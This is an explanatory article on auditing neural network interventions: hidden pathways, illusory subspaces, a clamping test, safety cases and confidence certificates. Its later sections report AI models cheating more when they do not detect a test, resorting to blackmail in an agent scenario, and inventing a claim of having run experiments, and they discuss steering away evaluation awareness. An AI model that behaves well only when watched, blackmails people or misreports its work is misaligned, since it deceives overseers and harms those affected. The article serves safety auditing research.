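expected effect in use = Σ (share of prompts of each kind in use × effect on that kind)

Suppose the 58-point drop in harmful instructions was measured only on direct requests, and the drop is 10 points when a request is framed as fiction. If users send equal numbers of both, the expected drop is 0.5 × 58 + 0.5 × 10 = 34 points. This calculation assumes that the effect on each kind of prompt is the same in use as in the test. It also requires a measured effect for every kind of prompt, and nobody can measure the effect on a jailbreak that hasn't been invented yet.

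## Can an intervention succeed through a pathway the model never uses?

Removing a component shows how much worse a model does without it. An auditor can also try to steer the model to a particular wrong answer. In the store sentence about Mary and John, the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small signal that the second name is the one to ignore. If an auditor replaces this signal with the one from a sentence in which John comes before Mary, the model should ignore the first name and answer "John". Damaging the model would not reliably produce that answer, so getting it looks like strong evidence that the auditor has found where the model stores the order of the names.

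This inference holds only if the altered model reaches its new answer the way the intact model would. The intervention may instead activate a hidden pathway, a route through the model that natural inputs never activate. The auditor then sees the expected answer but learns nothing about how the model normally works.

### Activations that no input produces

Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. One prompt gives the values (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). A researcher who takes the first neuron's value from the first prompt and the second neuron's from the second gets (1, 1), which is √2, or about 1.41, from zero. This point is outside the disc, so no prompt produces it, even though each value occurs naturally on its own.

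Now suppose a later neuron switches on only when the two values add up to more than 1.5. Inside the disc the sum is at most about 1.41, so the neuron stays off on every natural prompt. At (1, 1) the sum is 2 and the neuron switches on. If it happens to push towards the answer the researcher expected, the experiment will seem to confirm the hypothesis.

The disc example comes from *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), which proves that the problem is nearly unavoidable. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes avoids the problem. Activations would fill such a box only if each neuron could take any of its values regardless of the other neurons' values.

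Grant and colleagues also compared altered activations with natural ones for three common methods. In Llama 3 8B, they added the average difference between two conditions to an activation, and they replaced activations with the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few learned directions. In a different model, with 7 billion parameters, they swapped values along directions that an optimiser had found. In all three cases, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differed from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong. Ablation values can also be unnatural and may cause some self-repair, but the usual result is a wrong estimate of damage, whereas the interventions discussed here risk confirming a false explanation of how the model works.

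### Waking a dormant direction

Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, researchers often change an activation along one direction and leave the rest alone. If a is the activation on the prompt under test, a′ is the activation on another prompt and v is a direction of length 1, then

new activation = a + (v · a′ − v · a) · v

The direction v often comes from distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for one that makes the model give the desired answer.

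Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can succeed by combining two directions that are useless separately. One is disconnected, meaning that its value differs between the prompts but nothing later in the model depends on it. The other is dormant, meaning that changing its value would change the output, but the value is the same on every prompt.

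Let the horizontal axis be the disconnected direction and the vertical axis the dormant one, and let the output equal the vertical value. The tested prompt has the activation (1, 0) and the other prompt has (−1, 0), so the output is 0 on both. Along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, the other prompt has the value −1/√2 and the tested prompt has 1/√2, a difference of −√2. Multiplying this difference by v gives (−1, −1), and adding that to the tested prompt's activation (1, 0) gives (0, −1).

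| Direction replaced | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Vertical | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal | (0, −1) | −1 |

Replacing the value along the diagonal changes both coordinates. A difference in the horizontal coordinate, which the model doesn't use, therefore changes the vertical coordinate, which it does use.

The result can be exactly what a researcher hoped for. Makelov and colleagues describe a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

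hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

Normally, only the third unit carries x to the output. If x = 1 and we replace the value along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value for x = 5, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the third unit's value would also have given 5, but here that unit still holds 1, and the other 4 comes from the normally dormant second unit.

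In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries the order of the names. They searched in the MLP block of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name-movers. Wang and colleagues had found this block unimportant for the task. Its 3,072 neurons write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues also searched in the residual stream just after that layer, and tested both directions on names and sentence templates that they had not used in the search.

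| What they replaced, at the last token | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the block's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the part that name-mover queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

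A drop above 100% means that, on average, the model scores the wrong name above the right one. The residual-stream direction does well on both checks. Its effect hardly changes when the part that doesn't affect the name-movers is removed, and replacing the whole stream has about the same effect. In the MLP block, however, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that has no effect by itself, and replacing all the neurons slightly raises the right name's score relative to the wrong one. The researchers found a direction with an even larger effect after giving the block random weights, so the search can find such a direction even when the block has learned nothing.

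A second experiment used pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The search found directions in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL that made the model, for example, put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared without the disconnected part of the direction. Makelov and colleagues also showed that each direction corresponds to a small edit of the block's weights with nearly the same effect. Successfully editing a fact in a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stores the fact there.

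They expect such directions to be common. Suppose that one component writes a feature into the residual stream and a much later one uses it. Every MLP block in between receives the feature, so its neurons' activations will differ between prompts even if the block does nothing with it. The block can also write in nearly any direction, including the one that the later component depends on. The block therefore has both a disconnected and a dormant direction, whatever its function.

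### Is this an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, dispute both the name and the evidence. They agree that the geometry will be common, but they see it as a fact about how networks represent things, one that a good method ought to discover.

Their main technical objection is that removing the disconnected part can also make a faithful direction look unfaithful. In the copying network, the third unit is the faithful direction, (0, 0, 1). Part of it is disconnected, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With this shorter vector in the formula, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so only 20% of the full effect remains.

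The objection depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1 before it is used, as Makelov and colleagues do. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would strengthen their case, but in this example it weakens it. The hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction of the hidden layer affects the network's single output. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful one. Neither version of the test can identify the faithful direction in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test does not define an illusion. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP block writes in 768 dimensions.

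Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The direction in the MLP block flipped only 4.2% of answers, and they usually see much higher figures when a search has found something real. The logit difference can also drop by a large fraction when the probabilities barely change. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the rest on the other name, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share one job, and that three components that each lowered the logit difference by half its original value would together flip the answer.

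The objection to the factual experiment is harder to answer. The researchers fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the search only had to find a direction that made the model return the other answer. In the published version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

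The remaining question is partly which parts of a model count as real. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of the copying network's hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the faithful one. One could also argue that the MLP block in GPT-2 holds two directions that both carry the order of the names and cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because the same account would have to apply to nearly every MLP block between two communicating components. For an auditor, how GPT-2 uses the MLP block matters more than whether the direction is called illusory. Changing the direction in that block does influence the output, but the −8% for the whole block is good evidence that GPT-2 does not normally rely on it to track the names.

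### Harmless and harmful divergence

In Grant and colleagues' account, whether a divergence from natural activations is harmful depends on the claim being made. Divergence is harmless to many claims if later computation ignores it, for example because the change lies in a disconnected direction or alters the size of a value when only its sign matters. Divergence can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway. This undermines a claim about the model's natural mechanism, but it may not matter to an auditor who claims only that a direction is enough to control the model.

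Their main example is a small circuit that receives four numbers and has three hidden units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The circuit outputs class A if any unit is active, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs. A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

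| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention succeeds on both B inputs. On the first, it activates unit 3, which no natural input activates. On the second, it activates unit 1, which also detects natural A inputs. The success rate is 100%, even though half of the successes use a pathway that is inactive on all natural inputs.

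A hidden pathway can also leave the output unchanged in one context but alter it in another. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. When the context is 0, the altered first B input still gives A. When it is 0.9, the active third unit changes the output to C, although none of the natural inputs would give C at that value. A test only at 0 would miss this, and nobody can test every context.

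To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the loss that the search for a direction minimises. They average the natural activations that already have the properties the altered activation is supposed to have. If h is the altered activation and h* is this average, then

total loss = search loss + ε · (½ · |h − h*|² − ½ · cos(h, h*))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two and ε sets the weight of the new term. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small ε brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the success rate. In an artificial task with ten classes, a modified version that acts only on the relevant directions reduced the distance between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, with success above 99% either way. The directions it found also worked better on classes they had not been fitted to.

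The term penalises harmless divergence as much as harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues leave open how to tell the two apart. They say the term lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

### Planting hidden pathways

Nobody knows which interventions on an ordinary model succeed for the wrong reason, so there is nothing to check a detector against. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and the Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each added unit computes

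activity = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP block, u is a chosen direction and b is slightly more than the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model's answers to them stay the same. An intervention that pushes x further along u switches the unit on.

The benchmark has two main tasks. In one, the model chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". In the other, it chooses between "is" and "are". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream and could check any successful one by switching off the planted units. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

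An obvious way to detect successes that work through the wrong mechanism is to measure how far the altered activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried two measures, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest (local PCA). They scored each by its ROC-AUC for ranking wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones. On the gender task both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. One plausible reason is that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while changing it through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger edit. Closeness to natural activations is therefore not a reliable sign that an intervention worked for the right reason.

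### The clamping test

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the altered activation. It needs no knowledge of where the planted units are:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group the runs by answer. For each group, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Carry out the intervention, and note the model's answer and its margin, which is the size of the logit difference between the two options.
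3. Repeat the intervention, but force every later neuron into the range recorded for natural runs with the same answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the one before.
4. Measure how much of the margin disappears, and divide by the typical margin in natural runs.

Suppose the typical margin is 3. After an intervention, the margin in favor of "she" is 4, but with the neurons clamped it is only 0.5. The score is (4 − 0.5)/3, or about 1.17. A change in a disconnected direction scores zero because it does not affect any later neuron.

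The test worked well when the pathway drove individual units outside their natural range, with an ROC-AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 across models and tasks. Some of these cases were easy by design because the planted units were new ones that are always inactive in natural runs. Clamping switches these units off, which is nearly the same operation used to define the right answer.

In the hardest version, Liu and Chen spread the pathway over 128 existing neurons and kept each one within its natural range. Only the combination is unnatural, just as the point (1, 1) lies outside the disc even though each coordinate is within range. Clamping each neuron separately cannot correct this, so Liu and Chen also tried moving each layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural ones before clamping.

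| Model | Task | Clamping alone | Moving, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Is or are | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Is or are | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Is or are | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Is or are | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The extra step helps in the three larger models, but on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B it still does no better than guessing. Liu and Chen regard these combinations as an open problem.

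### Searches that find the shortcut

An optimiser selects whatever produces the desired answer, so it may find a hidden pathway more often than chance would. Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on the models with planted pathways. On the gender task, when the pathways drove units out of range, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions got more than half of their margin from those pathways. The search exploited the harder, in-range pathways in only 6% to 25% of its successes. Results varied more on the choice between "is" and "are". In GPT-2 small, the successes mostly used the model's own mechanism, while in Qwen2.5-7B, 47% to 76% of them used out-of-range pathways.

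The researchers then barred the search from the model's genuine direction and from the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. The search still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the gender prompts when out-of-range pathways were present, and those pathways caused at least three quarters of the successes. An auditor who didn't know about the pathways might take this result as proof of a second, independent representation of gender.

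Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because no earlier component can bypass it. These experiments also qualify that advice, since Liu and Chen searched there and still found hidden pathways later in the model.

Liu and Chen tested a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers, but only in GPT-2 small. The penalty cut the share of successful gender interventions that used out-of-range pathways from nearly all to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. It did not fix the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still used those pathways, because the penalty cannot redirect the search to the genuine route when that route is unavailable.

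### Do unmodified models have hidden pathways?

The planted pathways were strong and easy to reach, so these percentages do not measure how often hidden pathways mislead researchers in practice. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the same four models without the added units and counted the successes that scored above 1. A score above 1 means that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin.

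Standard interventions rarely relied on out-of-range activity to succeed. In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on it for any method and task, and in Qwen2.5-7B none did. A restricted search can also succeed without relying on such activity. In Pythia-6.9B, a search that excluded the genuine direction and one main direction of variation still succeeded on 24% to 33% of prompts, and none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The genuine signal probably extends over more directions than the researchers excluded.

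Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. In the restricted search for a way to switch between "is" and "are", 49 of 154 successes scored above 1 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded, or about 30% in both cases. On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases arose at the last token and involved neurons that are active in natural runs but that the intervention drove beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody can check the answer without planted units. The clamping may also exaggerate how much a decision depends on unnatural activity, since later layers can react to the clamping itself.

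The low figures for the other models do not rule out wrong-mechanism successes. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of such successes when individual units left their natural range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unnatural. An unmodified model could rely heavily on such combinations and still score close to zero. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it cannot detect pathways through attention heads or other positions. In the two largest models, Liu and Chen checked only every second MLP block. They took the natural ranges from the same templated prompts they used for the interventions, and ordinary text might give different ranges.

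## Which isolation methods can support a safety case?

A safety case connects evidence, such as the damage from an ablation, to a decision about using a system. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that safety cases were formally introduced in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers and health services have since adopted them, and AI developers have begun to.

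### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose a developer disables 12 attention heads before releasing a model, because removing them stopped it from giving harmful instructions. The safety case might contain:

- Claim: when users ask the released model for harmful instructions, it will provide them less than once in 1,000 requests.
- Evidence: the edited model provided them twice in 10,000 test requests.
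- Argument: the test requests resemble the ones users will make, and the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

A safety case can rest on accurate evidence and still make a false claim if its argument is wrong. A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. A jailbreak that works on the edited model defeats the claim. A sign that the model recognises tests defeats the argument, because the 10,000 test requests no longer support the claim, even though it may still be true. Self-repair usually defeats the argument too. A head whose removal changes nothing may be idle, but the unchanged output is no longer good evidence that it is.

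Leaving out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim hides such doubts. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what such a structure looks like for current models. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Four narrower claims support it, and the last relies on Anthropic's alignment assessment of them. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This is a potential defeater of the inference from the assessment to the fourth claim.

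### What reviewers ask of the evidence

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument runs:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation.
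2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm in this way.

The logic is valid. DeepMind tested the second step with evaluations, and the reviewers looked for counterexamples to the first. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls, not stealth. Only the CrowdStrike case meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at losses of $1 billion, but one counterexample is enough to cast doubt on the first step.

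Ablation could at most have helped with the second step, by showing that the model lacks an ability. No ablation experiment could have corrected a mistake about which abilities matter.

The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not defined important terms. It did not say how much harm counts as severe, whether "the model" includes its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" covers a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Ablation results need the same details, because a test on the network alone may not apply to a system that can search the web and keep notes.

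Feakins and colleagues object that developers write most AI safety cases when a model is nearly ready for release. They point out that a plane is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in tests. They want the safety case to begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. For an ablation result, this means recording which version of the model the auditor tested and repeating the test after further training, since training may move a behaviour to other heads.

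A separate worry is that nobody making the decision understands the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but that time pressure and AI-written documents have made it weaker evidence. They would require a written justification that addresses whether the argument holds together, whether facts support it, whether its simplifications are true enough for this decision, and whether it agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it doesn't.

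Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is false but accurate enough to be useful. A circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small is accurate enough to explain how the model usually picks the right name, but not to support a claim that nothing else in the model could pick it.

Barrett and colleagues would also ask decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. Prediction is probably the easiest of these to check for a circuit. The auditor can write down the expected effect of removing the circuit, alone or with its supposed backups, and then run the experiment. Barrett and colleagues applied their method to two scenarios and found it workable, but have not yet checked whether their tests measure a decision-maker's understanding.

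### Four claims and the tests they need

"These heads are responsible for the behaviour" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. In the table, "matched controls" refers both to random sets of similar components and to tasks that closely resemble the behaviour under study.

| Claim | Isolation test | Error that would defeat it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component plays no part in the behaviour | Ablate it alone and together with likely partners | Later components make up for the loss | Measure its direct effect, hold later components at their ordinary outputs, and try other replacement values |
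| The circuit is the only route to the behaviour | Ablate the circuit and leave the rest intact | A backup works on prompts outside the test, or the removal broke the whole model | Search the ablated model for backups, for example by conditional co-ablation, and use matched controls |
| Disabling the circuit will prevent the behaviour in deployment | Make the permanent edit and test the whole edited system | New prompts, tools or further training bring the behaviour back, or the model acts differently under test | Attack the edited system, retrain it, vary the signs of a test, and monitor it after release |
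| The behaviour works by a stated mechanism | Change each step and see whether the output changes as the mechanism predicts | A hidden pathway produces the predicted output | Apply the clamping test, and use adversarial ablation on the parts that supposedly do not matter |

A faithfulness score does not measure whether other components could also produce a behaviour, so it cannot support the claim that a circuit is the only route to that behaviour, although researchers often cite it for this purpose. To test the claim, the auditor has to disable the circuit. If the behaviour survives, the claim is false, but if it disappears, the claim has passed only one test, on one set of prompts.

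The claim about deployment differs from the others because it concerns the edited model. Self-repair distorts an auditor's measurement of what a head does in the intact model, but it is part of how the edited model will work in deployment, so a test of the edited model already includes it. The auditor also doesn't have to choose between zero and mean ablation, because the test uses whichever value the developer will build in. Even a hidden pathway doesn't undermine this claim if the edit reliably prevents the behaviour.

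The deployment claim is hard to support because it covers a wide range of situations. Suppose the edited model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a random sample of those that users make. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this test about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which allows up to about 10,000 failures in a million such requests. People who want the harmful answer will also search for prompts that work, so their requests will soon stop resembling the sample.

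A claim about mechanism can support a safety case because it helps an auditor predict how the model will respond to prompts nobody has tried. Rewording a harmful request should make little difference if the model refuses because it recognises the harm, but may be enough to get around the refusal if the model is recognising certain phrases. Claims about mechanism also require the most evidence, however, and an auditor who only wants to disable a behaviour may not need one.

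### Why a single null result is weak evidence of absence

An auditor who ablates a head and sees no change in the behaviour can't conclude that the head plays no part in it, because self-repair may have hidden the head's contribution, as it largely did for the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small.

A calculation with invented figures shows how little such a result may be worth. Suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that the head contributes and that it does not. If it does not contribute, the test finds no change 95% of the time. If it does, compensation is strong enough to hide the effect 60% of the time. After a result of no change, the probability that the head plays no part is

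0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

This is only slightly better than the 50% the auditor started with. Now suppose that ablating the head together with its likely backups reduces the chance of missing a real contribution to 10%. The same result then gives

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 90%

Repeating the original ablation on another 1,000 prompts of the same kind would have helped much less. More prompts reduce random error, but the model may compensate for the ablation on every one of them.

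A test can also miss a head's contribution for reasons other than compensation. A matched prompt may supply the same information that the auditor meant to remove. The score may not measure what the head changes. For example, the logit difference stays the same when a head raises the logits of both names equally. The head may also matter only on prompts that the test does not include.

A large drop in performance after an ablation can have other explanations, such as general damage, but an auditor can test the main ones with a few controls. Proving that a head plays no part in a behavior is harder, because the auditor would have to rule out every group of components that might hide the head's effect, and even GPT-2 small has too many such groups to test. That makes it the least suitable claim to base on one ablation. The auditor could defend a narrower claim, such as that removing the head,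 alone or with its eight likeliest backups, changes the rate of harmful answers by at most 2 points on a named set of prompts.

### What a statistical certificate guarantees

Figures such as "at most 2 points" need a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides one for experiments that change a model's internals. The auditor first declares which prompts and which interventions the claim covers, and chooses a score between 0 and 1. The target is the average score over everything declared. If the auditor draws n test cases at random, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

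|measured average − true average| ≤ √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and 2,000 runs, the margin is 0.030.

This formula requires the auditor to fix the number of runs in advance. In practice, people watch the results as they arrive and may stop when the results look good, which makes a favourable error more likely. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, whose guarantee holds no matter when the auditor stops. The simplest kind has a wider margin, 0.070 after 2,000 runs.

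A more efficient kind works like a series of bets. To test whether the true average could be m, the auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each run by

1 + λ · (score − m)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the score. If m really is the average, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can reject m when it does. Suppose every run scores 0.97, and the auditor bets λ = 0.5 against an average of 0.90. Each run multiplies the stake by 1.035, and it passes 20 after 88 runs.

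Asiaee applied this to the name task in GPT-2 small. Each intervention copied a circuit's outputs from an ordinary run into a run on an altered prompt, and the score was the share of the ordinary logit difference that the copying restored. For circuits of 3 to 13 heads, it took 102 to 118 runs to certify an average score of at least 0.90. The simpler method needed nearly 2,000 runs for the three largest circuits and had not certified the other two after that many.

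The circuit of three name-mover heads restored 96.4% on average, but removing those heads from an ordinary run lowers the logit difference by only 11%. Both figures can be right because the first comes from putting the heads' output into a model that lacks the answer, and the second comes from taking it out of a model that has backups. A certificate for the 96.4% supports the claim that these heads can supply the answer, but not the claim that the model needs them.

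The strength of the intervention matters as much as its direction. Asiaee also tested compressed versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Each test involved swapping some internal values for those from another image and checking whether the full and compressed networks still agreed. One version, which kept 256 of 512 units, agreed with the full network 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of a swap, and 68.9% when the chance was 50%. An auditor could certify fidelity above 0.95 with the milder swaps, but not even above 0.90 with the stronger ones.

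The method lets an auditor look for failures without biasing the result. If the auditor tests suspicious interventions more often than the declared distribution calls for, the method gives each of those scores correspondingly less weight. In one comparison this roughly doubled the number of runs needed to certify a high score, so it is more useful for finding failures than for saving time. An auditor who tests many circuits and reports the best one also has to widen the confidence intervals. With separate 95% intervals for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, about seven could be expected to miss the true value.

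The calculation does not check that the declared interventions are the right ones. If they remove heads only one at a time, the certificate will still be valid but won't detect backups. The average can also hide rare failures, since a mean of 0.99 is compatible with complete failure on one case in a hundred. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 hides overshooting, because a circuit that restores 200% on a prompt gets the same score as one that restores 100%. Asiaee says the method solves an estimation problem, and leaves open whether the chosen measure captures the mechanism of interest.

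### Suppressing a representation in a real audit

Developers of large models already report interventions of this general kind in system cards, which describe how a new model was tested. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes an experiment on inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

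In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and peralice calls the results tentative, but they suggest that newer models may respond much more strongly to signs of a test.

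An auditor cannot remove every such sign from a prompt, so a natural alternative is to suppress the model's internal response to them. The usual tool is a steering vector. The auditor collects pairs of prompts, one resembling a test and the other resembling ordinary use, and calculates

v = average activation on test prompts − average activation on ordinary prompts

During the audit, each activation a in the chosen layer then becomes

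new activation = a − α · v

where α sets the strength. Unlike a replacement of the component's whole output, this changes the activation only along one direction. But it subtracts the same amount whether the signal is strong or weak. If the signal on one prompt has a strength of 2 and the auditor subtracts 5, the result is −3, a value that the model may never produce.

The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a model with public weights. The team subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness and measured how often the model resorted to blackmail in a scenario that gave an AI agent the opportunity. As a control, it made other vectors in the same way from pairs unrelated to tests, such as descriptions of where a book is. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that the control vectors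 changed the rate of blackmail as much as the evaluation-awareness vectors did.

Without the control, an auditor who saw the blackmail rate rise from 20% to 45% (invented figures) might have concluded that GLM-5 had been holding back because it recognised the test. If vectors about books also raise the rate to 45%, the auditor has no grounds for that conclusion, because the disturbance itself may have changed the model's behaviour, whatever the vector's subject.

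The control vectors test whether the effect is specific to the signal that the team subtracted, but the reported result does not show whether later layers rebuilt that signal. A researcher could check by measuring the signal again after each later layer. Suppose the intervention removes a signal of strength 3 at layer 20, but attention heads that draw on other parts of the prompt restore it to strength 2 by layer 30. An unchanged blackmail rate would then show little about how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test. The researcher could also subtract the signal at every later layer, with control vectors at the same layers and strengths, and see whether the result changes.

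Compensation matters most when suppression appears to change nothing. Developers would most like to report this result because it suggests that the model behaves well for reasons unrelated to the test. An auditor should treat it like any other null result from a single intervention.

The technique can work when researchers know what it should reveal. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to behave differently in tests, for example by adding type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program uses) to its Python code only when it recognised an evaluation. Adding a steering vector made the model act during evaluation as it would in deployment. The researchers could check this because they had trained the model to behave differently in the two settings. Nobody knows in advance how an ordinary model will behave in deployment, which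 is what an auditor wants to learn.

Anthropic also steered Claude Mythos Preview with vectors for emotions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card, reports that vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more frequent and vectors for negative emotions made them less frequent. One would hardly guess this from the vectors' names. The GLM-5 result is a good reason to ask how much vectors for unrelated concepts would have changed the frequency of destructive actions.

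Other audits read internal states without changing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a Claude investigator that examined transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, a separate system that turns an activation into a description in words. In one transcript, the audited model could not run code, yet it wrote that one of its two game strategies "wins decisively" in its own runs. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

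The transcript is enough to show that the model's statement was false. The activation reading adds evidence that the model represented the statement as invented, but the section reports no experiment that suppressed this representation to test whether the model would still make the statement. All the activations analyzed came from an early snapshot of the model. In Feakins and colleagues' view, a safety case would have to explain why the findings still apply to the version Anthropic released.

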